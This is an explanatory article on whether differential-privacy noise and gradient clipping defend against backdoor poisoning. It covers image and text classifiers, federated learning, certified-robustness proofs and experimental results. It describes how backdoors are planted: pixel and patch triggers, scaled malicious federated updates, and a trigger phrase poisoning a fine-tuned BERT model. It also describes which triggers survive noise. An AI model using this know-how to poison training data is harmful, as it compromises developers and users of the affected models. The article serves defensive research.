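# Differential privacy noise as a defense against backdoor poisoning in centralized and federated training

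## Backdoor attacks, differential privacy and federated learning explained

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds altered examples to a machine learning model's training data so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, and then gives the output the attacker wants. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one piece of data can change the result of a computation. Machine learning developers usually obtain it by adding random noise during training, to protect the people whose data the model learns from. The same limit applies to each poisoned example, which raises the question of whether training with privacy noise stops a backdoor or only weakens it. Published studies disagree, and *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) described earlier work on the most common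 form of noisy training as inconclusive.

### A backdoor in an image classifier

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built one of the first backdoors in a modern neural network. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a small network that reads 99.5% of the digits correctly. They copied randomly chosen training images, lit a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where ordinary images are dark, and gave each copy a false label. For example, they labeled every marked 1 as a 5. Then they trained the network on the original and marked images together.

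The strokes in a marked copy still look like a 1, so the network can fit the label 5 only by learning to associate it with the pixel, which is easy to learn. The pixel is the backdoor's trigger, the pattern that activates it. Gu and his co-authors repeated the attack for all 90 pairs of true and false digit. Error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over the untampered network, and the network failed to assign the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of marked digits. A developer who tests only on ordinary images would see nothing wrong. In a second experiment, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on a traffic sign. The network classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, and its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% without the backdoor.

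In that work the attacker runs the whole training process, so noise cannot help, because the attacker would leave it out. The defense suits a weaker attacker, who can add or alter some of the data but does not control the rest of the process. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) cites other work from 2017 in which the same kind of attack succeeded even without access to the training procedure and with far fewer poisoned examples. It also describes other kinds of triggers, including a pair of glasses that changes the identity a face recognition system reports and a phrase that makes a language model produce offensive text.

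The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. Before trying any defense, Razmi and colleagues measured 98.1% attack success and 91.24% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 100% attack success and 98.92% clean accuracy on MNIST.

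Attack success rate and clean accuracy need to be considered together. A ten-class model that noise has reduced to random guessing would have an attack success rate of about 10%, but its clean accuracy would also be about 10%, so the low attack success rate would not indicate a good defense. This is a practical risk because Razmi and colleagues found that adding more noise generally lowered both numbers. The important measure is how far attack success rate falls for a given loss in clean accuracy.

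### What differential privacy guarantees

Let M be a randomized training procedure that takes a dataset and returns a model. Two datasets are adjacent if one contains a single record that the other lacks and they match otherwise. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, define M as (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair d and d′ and every set S of possible outputs,

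$$\Pr[M(d)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S]+\delta .$$

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small term δ. The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives a stronger guarantee. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. At ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, so the inequality alone rules out very little. The term δ allows a small probability that the e^ε bound fails, and Abadi and his co-authors recommend setting it below one divided by the number of records.

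The set S can be any set of models, including all those that carry a particular backdoor, so a privacy guarantee is relevant to poisoning. The guarantee covers one record at a time. A property known as group privacy extends it to several poisoned records, but the guarantee weakens as their number grows.

This inequality covers changes to the training data, but a backdoor attacker also changes the test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore counts a system as robust only if its prediction stays the same when both change within set limits, and it combines randomized training with noise on the test input.

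### DP-SGD step by step

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes a gradient for each example in a small batch. Each gradient is the direction of parameter change that most increases the model's error on that example. SGD averages these gradients, moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats with a new batch. DP-SGD, the method of Abadi and colleagues, adds operations between computing the gradients and averaging them.

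1. Draw a random batch B of examples from the training set.
2. Compute the gradient g(x) separately for each example x in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a fixed bound C, scale it down to length C, and otherwise leave it alone.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum, with standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
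6. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters θ, using a learning rate η.

In notation close to that of *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), with |B| for the batch size, the clipping and the noisy average are

$$\bar g(x)=g(x)\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g(x)\rVert_2}\right),\qquad \tilde g=\frac{1}{|B|}\left(\sum_{x\in B}\bar g(x)+z\right),\quad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I),$$

and the update is θ ← θ − η g̃.

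Differentially private training clips each example's gradient before averaging, because one enormous gradient could otherwise dominate the average. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, uses this order. Many developers clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, and they can usually do so after averaging. The noise scales with C, the most that one example can add to the sum, so that it can mask that example's contribution.

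Clipping and noise both reduce accuracy. Clipping distorts the gradients of honest examples too, and a looser clipping bound requires more noise. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that DP-SGD often degrades performance significantly and is highly sensitive to the clipping bound, noise multiplier, learning rate and batch size. Two groups can therefore get quite different results when they use DP-SGD against the same backdoor.

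Each step also uses up some privacy, and an accounting method adds up the total. Abadi and colleagues proved that, within a certain range of ε, it is enough to choose

$$\sigma\;\ge\;c\,\frac{q\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

where q is the probability that a given example enters a batch, T is the number of steps and c is a constant. For a run with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and T = 10,000, their method gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier method gives 9.34. The noise is identical in both calculations and only the proof differs. The reported ε is thus an upper bound on privacy loss. It is an unreliable guide to how much noise a backdoor actually had to overcome, and comparisons between papers need the noise multiplier and the clipping bound as well.

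### Why noise can weaken a repeated poison without erasing it

Suppose a hypothetical batch of 100 examples is trained with a clipping bound C = 1 and a noise multiplier σ = 1, and one poisoned example has a gradient of length 20. Without clipping, that example would contribute 20/100 = 0.2 to the average gradient. Clipping reduces its length to 1 and its contribution to 0.01. The Gaussian noise in the average has a standard deviation of 1/100 = 0.01 in every direction, including that of the poisoned gradient, so in a single step the poisoned example's contribution is no larger than one standard deviation of the noise.

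Now suppose that every batch contains one such example and that it always pushes the same way. After 100 steps its contributions add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1.0. The noise is independent from step to step, so much of it cancels, and its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The poison now stands ten times above the noise. (Both figures leave out the learning rate, which scales them equally.)

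The picture changes if the poison is rare. In a training set of 50,000 images, one poisoned image per batch of 100 means about 500 poisoned images in all. A single poisoned image would enter a batch only once in 500 steps. After 10,000 steps its pushes would total 0.2, against noise of 1.0, and the noise would hide it. With k poisoned examples the ratio of push to noise is

$$\frac{k\,q\,\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}.$$

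Apart from k, these are the quantities in the privacy theorem above. For a fixed δ, the ratio is roughly proportional to kε, so a privacy budget that masks the effect of one poisoned record may not mask the effect of five hundred.

This calculation simplifies real training, where the gradient of a poisoned example shrinks as the model learns the trigger, honest examples may push the model the opposite way, and successive poisoned updates rarely point in exactly the same direction. But it separates two effects that experiments often mix. Clipping produced the twentyfold cut in the first step without any randomness, and the noise then determined how many repetitions the attacker needed.

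### Federated learning and the three places for noise

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays with its owners, for instance on their phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced it along with the federated averaging algorithm. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random subset of the participants, or clients. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data, often for several passes, and returns the result. The server averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more data, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

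In federated learning, the server never sees the training data, and an attacker who controls a client controls everything that client sends. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual attack. The attacker trains a backdoored copy of the model and multiplies the update (the difference from the model the server sent) so that it survives the averaging. With 30 equally weighted clients in a round, a factor of 30 is enough to replace the shared model almost entirely, provided the other updates are small. The multiplied update tends to have a very large norm, so clipping is an obvious countermeasure. The backdoor may not need a mark added to the input. In the paper's experiments, the attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by certain people as 1s, so the handwriting served as the trigger.

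Under central differential privacy, the server clips each client's whole update, averages the updates and adds Gaussian noise. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues developed this method in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017), and *DP-LAC* (2026) still treats it as the standard one. The guarantee covers whole clients, because two datasets count as adjacent if they differ by all the examples of one user. The clients have to trust the server to add the noise. In the 2017 experiments, a next-word prediction model trained on the data of 763,430 users reached the same 17.5% accuracy with a guarantee of ε = 4.6 as without one. To match that accuracy, the server had to average about 5,000 users per round instead of 100, which took roughly 60 times the computation. Averaging over more users reduces the effect of the noise, so a large federation can keep its accuracy at a level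 of protection where a small one could not.

In local differential privacy, the clients add the noise. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) have each client run DP-SGD on its own data before it sends anything. The unit of privacy is then a single record in that client's dataset. This is a looser use of the term than the strict one, under which a client's message would reveal almost nothing about any of its data. Because clients add the noise themselves, a malicious client can skip it.

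Weak differential privacy puts the noise back on the server but does not aim to protect privacy. Sun and colleagues clip the updates and add only as much noise as they find sufficient to weaken the attack. The formal unit of privacy is still the client, but the guarantee is nearly meaningless because, as Naseri and colleagues point out, the privacy loss accumulates over the rounds and leaves a very large ε. Norm bounding, which clips the updates without adding noise, gives no privacy guarantee.

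The choice of unit matters for poisoning because attackers in a federation control clients, each of which may hold many records. An attacker with one phone and 100 poisoned images counts as one unit under central differential privacy and as 100 units under a record-level guarantee. Group privacy can in principle convert a record-level guarantee into a client-level one, but McMahan and colleagues judged this impractical in their setting, where one user may contribute thousands of examples.

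## What the privacy guarantee proves about a backdoored model

The definition of differential privacy compares two training sets that differ by a single record. An attacker who plants k poisoned records makes a larger change, but it breaks down into k single steps. Let D₀ be the clean training set and D_j the set after the attacker's first j changes. Each set in the chain D₀, D₁, …, D_k differs from the next by one record, so with δ = 0 the guarantee applies k times in a row:

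$$\Pr[M(D_k)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_{k-1})\in S]\;\le\;\dots\;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_0)\in S].$$

To apply group privacy to a backdoor, let S be the set of all models that give the attacker's label to a chosen triggered input. Poisoned training then produces a model in S at most e^{kε} times as often as clean training with the same noise would by accident.

The derivation does not depend on what the poisoned records contain. It holds even if the attacker knows the whole training set and the algorithm and spends unlimited effort crafting each record, as long as the random noise stays unknown to the attacker until the poison is in place. The count k depends on how adjacent datasets are defined. If they differ by adding or removing one record, overwriting an existing record counts as two changes.

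### A limit on the attacker's expected gain

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned group privacy into a bound on what an attacker can expect to achieve. They let a function C(θ) stand for the attacker's cost when training ends with the model θ, where a lower cost means a more successful attack. Because the noise makes the trained model random, the attacker can only aim at the average cost J(D) = E[C(M(D))]. For any poisoned set D̃ with at most k changed records, they proved that

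$$J(\tilde D)\ge e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D)\ \text{ if } C\ge 0,\qquad J(\tilde D)\ge e^{k\varepsilon}J(D)\ \text{ if } C\le 0.$$

In the proof, the average cost is an integral, over all thresholds a, of the probability that the cost lies beyond a. Differential privacy limits how much each of these probabilities can change, so it also limits how much the average cost can change.

Attack success rate fits the second case. Let C(θ) be minus the attack success rate (ASR) of θ on a fixed set of triggered test inputs. The bound becomes

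$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{poisoned}}]\;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E[\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}].$$

The expectation is over the training noise, so the inequality applies to the average over many training runs, and a single run can still produce a model with a working backdoor.

If ε = 1, δ = 0 and cleanly trained models give the attacker's label to 1% of triggered inputs, one poisoned record can raise that share to at most e × 1% ≈ 2.7%, and three can raise it to at most e³ × 1% ≈ 20%. For five records the formula gives 148%, which sets no limit. Applying the first case of the theorem to the inputs on which the attack fails is hardly better, with a ceiling of 99.3%. Ma and colleagues solve the bound for k, the number of poisoned records: to multiply the success rate by τ, an attacker needs at least ln(τ)/ε records. Going from 1% to 50% therefore takes at least four records at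 ε = 1 and at least 40 at ε = 0.1.

DP-SGD has a δ above zero, and the bound then gains a second term:

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{poisoned}}]\;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E[\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}]+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

With δ = 10⁻⁵, the three poisoned records in the example gain about another hundredth of a percentage point. That gain is small, but δ also matters in principle. Ma and colleagues point out that no attacker can reduce a positive cost to exactly zero when δ = 0, whereas a finite number of records might when δ > 0.

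Razmi and colleagues consider the bound loose and note that nobody had tied it to DP-SGD or practical backdoors. In Ma and colleagues' experiments on logistic and ridge regression, the attacks did not reach the bound. One reason they suggest is that the bound uses only the privacy property and ignores how the particular learner works.

### Why the clean model's response to the trigger matters

The bound multiplies a baseline, the rate at which cleanly trained models already give the attacker's label to triggered inputs. If the trigger is a single bright pixel in a corner, it presumably has little effect on a clean model, and the baseline is low. The baseline is higher for other triggers. In the handwriting attack by Sun and colleagues, for example, a clean model may also classify some of the 7s that serve as triggers as 1s. An attacker can also search for a pattern that pushes clean models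 toward the target label without any poisoning, and a guarantee about the training data does not protect against that.

The baseline comes from a clean model trained under the same noise, so it depends on the noise too. If the noise is so strong that a ten-class model guesses at random, the baseline is 10%, and a single poisoned record at ε = 1 could raise it to 27%. More noise therefore lowers the multiplier e^{kε} but can raise the baseline.

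The guarantee compares two models on the same input, but a user cares about how the poisoned model's answer on the triggered input compares with the clean model's answer on the ordinary input.

### From a bound on averages to a certificate for one prediction

A certificate is a proof about a single test input: no attack within stated limits changes the prediction on it. The usual way to obtain one is smoothing, in which the defender randomizes training, the model's parameters or the input many times and takes a majority vote over the resulting predictions. Suppose that randomized training yields a model that answers A with probability at least p_A, and that every other answer has probability at most p_B. After k changes to the data, group privacy with δ = 0 leaves A with at least e^{−kε}p_A and gives any rival at most e^{kε}p_B. The vote therefore cannot flip as long as

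$$e^{-k\varepsilon}p_A> e^{k\varepsilon}p_B,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k<\frac{\ln(p_A/p_B)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

The defender does not know whether the training set already contains poison, but the argument holds whether the changes add poison or remove it. Any dataset within k changes of the one at hand, including the unknown clean one, would lead to the same vote.

For this protection, the defender has to train many models to estimate p_A and p_B, and deploy their vote instead of a single model. A vote over many runs on the same data also loses the privacy guarantee that each run had on its own.

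A stable prediction can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that always outputs "3" would be certified against every attack. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the prediction is both correct and certified at a given attack size.

### Certificates for federated training

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe *CRFL* as the first general framework for certified robustness against backdoors in federated learning. In each round, the server averages the clients' updates into a new model, scales the whole model down if its parameter vector is longer than a bound ρ, and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every parameter. Central differential privacy instead clips each client's update. After the last round, the server clips the model once more, makes 1,000 noisy copies of it and takes a vote among them on each test input, abstaining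 if the vote is too close. The defender trains only once because all the copies come from one finished model.

The proof tracks two imaginary training runs, one with the attack and one without it, and measures the gap between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For R malicious clients who strike in the same round, the gap at the end is at most

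$$\frac{2R\sum_{i=1}^{R}\left(p_i\,\gamma_i\,\tau_i\,\eta_i\,r_i\,L\,\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\right)^2}{\sigma^2}\;\prod_{t}\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho_t}{\sigma_t}\right)-1\right).$$

For malicious client i, p_i is the client's weight in the average, γ_i the factor by which it inflates its update, τ_i its number of local training steps, η_i its learning rate and r_i the poisoned share of each batch. ‖Δ_i‖ measures how far the client changed each poisoned example, and L measures how strongly the gradient changes in response. The σ in the denominator is the noise in the attack round, and the product covers the rounds after that. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The prediction is safe if the gap is at most −log(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²).

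The product shows how later rounds weaken the backdoor. If ρ equals σ, each round multiplies the gap by at most 0.68, so ten rounds shrink it to about 2% of its original size or less. If ρ is five times σ, the factor differs from 1 only in the seventh decimal place, so later rounds contribute almost nothing to the proof. Xie and colleagues also found numerically that, above a certain ratio of ρ to σ, longer training hardly increased the size of the attack they could certify robustness against.

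Several assumptions narrow the result:

- The malicious clients attack once, all in the same round, and train honestly before and after it.
- The proof compares the clean and the poisoned model on the same test input, so the certificate covers poisoned training data but not the effect of adding the trigger at test time.
- The loss function must be convex and smooth, which rules out ordinary neural networks. The experiments use logistic regression on handwritten digits (MNIST), handwritten characters (EMNIST) and loan records.
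- In the experiments, the constant L comes from a formula for examples whose inputs change and whose labels do not, although most backdoor attacks also change the label.

Xie and colleagues certify robustness to changes of up to a certain size in each poisoned example, for a given number of malicious clients. Adding more noise allowed them to certify larger changes but reduced accuracy. The certified size shrank with more attackers, a larger poisoned share or a larger inflation factor, and grew with more clients in total. They argue that the noise can generally be smaller than a strong privacy guarantee would require. A concurrent method by Cao and colleagues states its guarantee directly in terms of the number of malicious clients, but requires training hundreds of federated models.

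*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested Xie and colleagues' defense against an attack called F3BA. Noise strong enough to cancel the attack in most rounds reduced the shared model's accuracy on the main task by nearly half, compared with plain federated averaging. This result does not contradict the theorem, but it suggests that defending against a strong attack with this method can require so much noise that the model is no longer useful.

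*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2023) extends Ma, Zhu and Hsu's argument to federated learning, according to Rose and Oprea's *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026). In the formulas above, k then counts malicious clients if the guarantee protects clients, and poisoned records if it protects records. A record-level certificate therefore applies to an attacker who adds bad data to an honest participant's phone, but not to one who controls the phone and can skip the noise.

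### Certificates that also cover the trigger

Two frameworks from 2026 cover both parts of a backdoor attack, the poisoned training set and the altered test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, May 2026) combines DP-SGD with Gaussian noise on the test input. It covers an attacker who can add or remove up to R training records of any content and change the test input by a limited Euclidean distance.

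The main technical step replaces the single pair (ε, δ) with a privacy profile, a function δ(ε) that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. The profile keeps information that one pair throws away. It also allows a computer to combine the noise in training with the noise on the input, even though the two have quite different forms. If p₁ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's, the prediction is safe when

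$$\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(p_1-\delta(\varepsilon)\bigr)+\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(1-p_2-\delta(\varepsilon)\bigr)>1.$$

The first term is the smallest share the attack can leave the winner, and the second is the smallest share it can leave all labels except the runner-up combined. If the two add up to more than 1, the winner must still be ahead. For a given R, the method checks each of the R + 1 mixes of additions and removals separately, because a single formula for all of them would give a weaker result.

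The published settings allow a rough estimate of what this buys. Saxena and colleagues took an image network (a ResNet-18) pretrained on the ImageNet collection and fine-tuned it on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They used a noise multiplier of 3, batches of 128 and eight passes over the data. They observed that, at such settings, the randomly sampled noisy steps behave almost like plain Gaussian noise. On that approximation, k poisoned images shift the outcome of training by

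$$\mu=\frac{k\,q\,\sqrt T}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations, which is the ratio of push to noise from the earlier calculation for a repeated poison. With q = 0.00256 and T = 3,125, each image adds about 0.048. A shift of μ can raise the probability of an event from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + μ). For p = 1% and 20 poisoned images, that gives about 8.5%. Chaining the one-record guarantee 20 times, with ε ≈ 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for the same training run, gives about 20%. The models and the noise are the same in both calculations, and only the proof has improved.

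The same approximation shows how large an attack a vote can withstand. If 99% of the trained models agree on a label and 1% choose another, the certificate holds as long as μ is below 2.33, which allows up to 48 added or removed training images, or about one in a thousand. If the attacker can also change the test image by a distance equal to the standard deviation of the noise added to it, the limit falls to about 44. Test images with a less decisive vote get a smaller certificate or none.

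Saxena and colleagues also fit an older defense, deep partition aggregation, into their framework. It splits the training set into N parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote, so R changes can corrupt at most R votes. With 100 parts and a vote of 99 to 1, it also withstands 48 changes, without adding noise to the gradients. However, each model trains on only a hundredth of the data, so such clear votes may be harder to get.

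Saxena and colleagues report an error in an earlier certificate for DP-SGD, from *Enhancing the Antidote* by Liu and colleagues (2023). They say its group-privacy analysis ignores that R poisoned records can together shift a gradient sum by more than a single record can, and they compare their results with a corrected version. Their own method requires the defender to train many models, and its guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so it would not cover an attacker who had poisoned the pretraining images.

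In Rose and Oprea's later framework, each model trains on a bag, a small random sample of the training set. The framework adds Gaussian or other noise to the images in the bag, to the test image, and sometimes to the training labels. It does not clip gradients or add noise to them. The attacker may replace training examples but may not insert or delete any. The framework limits how many examples can change, how much each training image can change, whether labels can change, and how much the test image can change.

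The proof uses f-divergences, a family of measures of the distance between distributions that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It bounds how far any permitted attack can shift the distribution of noisy bags and test images, then solves a small optimization problem to check whether a shift of that size could put the runner-up class ahead. Bagging makes the bound much tighter because the number of poisoned examples in a bag of size b follows a binomial distribution, so when b is small, most bags contain few or none. An earlier defense, RAB, trains every model on the entire noisy dataset, including all the poisoned examples. It would need noise that grows with the square root of the number of poisoned examples, which ruins accuracy.

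On a reduced version of MNIST with only the digits 1 and 7, Rose and Oprea's defense kept more than 45% certified accuracy with 2% of the training images poisoned, whereas RAB's certified accuracy was already trivial beyond 0.5%. The 45% figure applies to an attacker who changes each poisoned image and the test image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1 and leaves the labels alone. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white, as in the first *BadNets* attack, reaches that limit exactly. The 4 × 4 patch that Razmi and colleagues used as their trigger can change a grayscale image by a distance of up to 4, far over the limit. Both attacks also rely on false labels, which the figure does not cover.

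One poisoned image in 50 is about twenty times the rate in the DP-SGD estimate above, but the two rates are for different attackers and tasks. The DP-SGD certificate allows poisoned training records with any content and any label, and its task has ten classes. Rose and Oprea's advantage comes partly from restricting what the attacker can change. In their experiments on all ten MNIST digits, without a trigger at test time, limiting image changes to a length of 1 helped substantially. At a length of 2, the certificate was almost the same as the one bagging gives against unlimited changes. When they allowed false labels and added label noise to counter them, their method improved on plain bagging only in the tasks with two classes. On the 1-versus-7 task, it extended the certificate to 3.5% of the training set, again without a trigger at test time. Each of these results required an ensemble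 of 10,000 models on the MNIST tasks, or 1,000 on the CIFAR-10 tasks.

### What a missing certificate means

A certificate rules out every attack in the class it covers, including ones nobody has invented yet, whereas an experiment can show only that the tested attacks failed.

Even if a method certifies no predictions at 2% poisoning, an attack at that rate may still fail every time. Some proofs use deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The standard analysis of bagging, for instance, assumes that one poisoned example in a model's bag is enough to compromise that model, although Gu and his co-authors needed many marked images to plant their backdoors. In the DP-SGD estimate above, a better proof lowered the upper bound on the success rate of 20 poisoned images from 20% to 8.5% without changing the model. Neither number measures how often a real attack would succeed. Measuring that requires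 poisoning a training set, training on it with noise and counting the triggered inputs that get the attacker's label.

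## Experiments on models trained in one place

Between 2019 and 2023, several groups poisoned a training set held by a single developer, trained a model on it with clipping or noise, and measured how often the trigger still worked. The results ranged from eliminating the backdoor to leaving it almost intact. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the triggers, models and amounts of noise the groups used.

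### Clipping without noise on handwritten digits

Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy*, inverted four pixels in the bottom right corner of some MNIST digits and raised their labels by one, with 9 becoming 0. They poisoned 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the 60,000 training images and trained a small convolutional network. Ordinary training with 1% poison gave 98.95% clean accuracy and 97.12% attack success. With 0.5% poison, the attack succeeded about half the time.

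DP-SGD with a clipping bound of 1 and a noise multiplier of 0.1 cut attack success to between 0.25% and 0.39%, and clean accuracy stayed above 97%. Attack success was below 0.5% in every run, including a second series with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and clipping bounds from 0.5 to 3. Clipping without noise, which gives no privacy guarantee, was enough to cut attack success to 0.23%, 0.35% and 0.30% at the three poisoning rates, although Du and colleagues credit differential privacy with the result. Adding noise up to a multiplier of 0.1 changed these figures by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

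In any case, the noise would have been too small to mask the poisoned images if their clipped gradients had kept their full length and pointed the same way throughout training. With batches of 200 and 60 passes over the data, the ratio of push to noise from the first section, kq√T/σ, is about 1,300 for 300 poisoned images at a noise multiplier of 0.1.

A likely explanation is that honest images outvoted the poisoned ones. A marked 3 looks like any other 3 except for four pixels. Until the network has learned to use those pixels, the marked image pulls it toward calling 3s 4s, and ordinary 3s pull it back. Clipping keeps the long gradients of badly fitted images from tipping this balance. At a 5% poisoning rate, 19 honest images oppose each poisoned one, and the network never fits the poison. (The poisoned images also keep a high error, which makes them easier to find.)

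### One poisoned example or several

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured these gradients directly in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020). They first trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. They then added a white square to the corner of 1% of the training images, labeled those images "coat" and continued training for 20 passes over the data. In the early passes, the marked images had much longer gradients than ordinary ones. By the end, the difference had mostly gone, because the network had learned the square and no longer made large errors on the marked images. Clipping therefore has most of its effect early, while the backdoor is forming.

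Hong and colleagues used the white square only to study gradients. They tested DP-SGD against attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy and against a targeted attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen test image without any trigger. The paper is therefore weak evidence for or against DP-SGD as a backdoor defense. Razmi and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence against DP-SGD, calling its outcome "not promising on backdoor (insertion) attacks".

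Experiments with the targeted attack do separate the effect of clipping from that of noise. On a model that sorts shopping records into 100 customer types, a single poisoned record succeeded against 46.6% of targets. Tightening the clipping bound to 0.1 reduced that to 9.3%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. When the attacker could add several poisoned records and the defense was clipping alone, the attack succeeded against more than 94% of targets at every clipping bound. The average number of records it needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43 as the bound fell from 8 to 0.1. Adding noise with a multiplier of 0.4 reduced success to 7.1% and raised the average number of records to 27.5, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

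This fits the earlier calculation for a repeated poison, and it shows that making noise strong enough to matter can ruin the model.

### Photographs and a weak setting that failed

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, report the clearest failure of DP-SGD, which they tested as a comparison for their own defense. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a noise multiplier of 0.1, as in some of the MNIST runs above. The attacker's target was always the same class.

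| Trigger | Share of training images poisoned | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 checkerboard | 1% | 100.00% | 99.90% |
| 2 × 2 checkerboard | 1% | 100.00% | 99.69% |
| 2 × 2 random pattern | 1% | 98.54% | 4.13% |
| Marks in four corners, labels left correct | 1% | 88.64% | 99.40% |
| Faint cartoon image over the whole picture | 5% | 98.47% | 67.93% |
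| Faint random pattern over the whole picture | 5% | 100.00% | 99.92% |
| Slight warping of the whole picture | 5% | 95.04% | 57.60% |

Clean accuracy fell from about 94% to about 71%, and the backdoor survived in most cases. DP-SGD even raised the success rate of the attack with correct labels. The two 2 × 2 patches were tested at the same poisoning rate, yet one worked almost every time and the other almost never, so a test with one trigger doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

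Two differences in design probably help explain why a similar setting stopped the backdoor on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Du and colleagues' attack gives each digit a different false label, so the network has to recognize both the digit and the mark to give the attacker's answer. In Gao and colleagues' patch attacks, the network only has to learn to assign any image with the patch to the target class. The ordinary task is also harder on CIFAR-10. A small network can reach 97% accuracy on MNIST under tight clipping, while the CIFAR-10 network reached only 71%. When clipping slows the learning of photographs this much, a bold, identical patch may be the easiest feature to learn.

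Gao and colleagues report one noise level for DP-SGD, and a different setting might have done better. Their own defense, which trains on deliberately distorted images, averaged 81.6% clean accuracy and 2.4% attack success over the same seven attacks.

### Text classifiers with a trigger phrase

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, put the words "differential privacy" at the start of some training texts and gave those texts a false label. They poisoned 100 of 25,000 film reviews (IMDb), 500 of 560,000 encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) and 25 of 5,452 short questions (TREC). The largest of their three models was BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters that they fine-tuned as a classifier. They measured attack success as the rate at which texts with the trigger get the attacker's label, minus the rate for the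 same texts without the trigger, so it can fall slightly below zero.

They varied clipping and noise separately. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success for BERT, in percent.

| Setting | Film reviews | Encyclopedia entries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping bound 1 | 88.2 / 90.7 | 95.6 / 75.1 | 95.8 / 100.0 |
| Clipping bound 10⁻⁴ | 87.4 / 50.1 | 99.3 / 99.4 | 96.4 / 100.0 |
| Clipping bound 10⁻⁵ | 84.8 / −0.9 | 99.2 / −0.2 | 95.4 / 100.0 |
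| Clipping bound 10⁻⁷ | 50.3 / −1.4 | 98.8 / −0.2 | 62.0 / 16.0 |
| Noise multiplier 0.01 | 86.4 / 4.3 | 99.1 / 0.0 | 96.2 / 100.0 |
| Noise multiplier 0.1 | 84.1 / −1.6 | 98.9 / −0.2 | 87.2 / 80.2 |
| Noise multiplier 1 | 72.8 / −1.0 | 84.1 / 0.1 | 40.4 / 0.0 |

On the reviews and the encyclopedia entries, clipping or noise alone stopped the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. On the encyclopedia entries, tightening the clipping bound from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ cut attack success from 99.4% to zero. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so a defender could not have told from it that the looser bound gave almost no protection. On the questions, the trigger still worked 16% of the time at a clipping bound of 10⁻⁷, even though BERT had lost a third of its accuracy.

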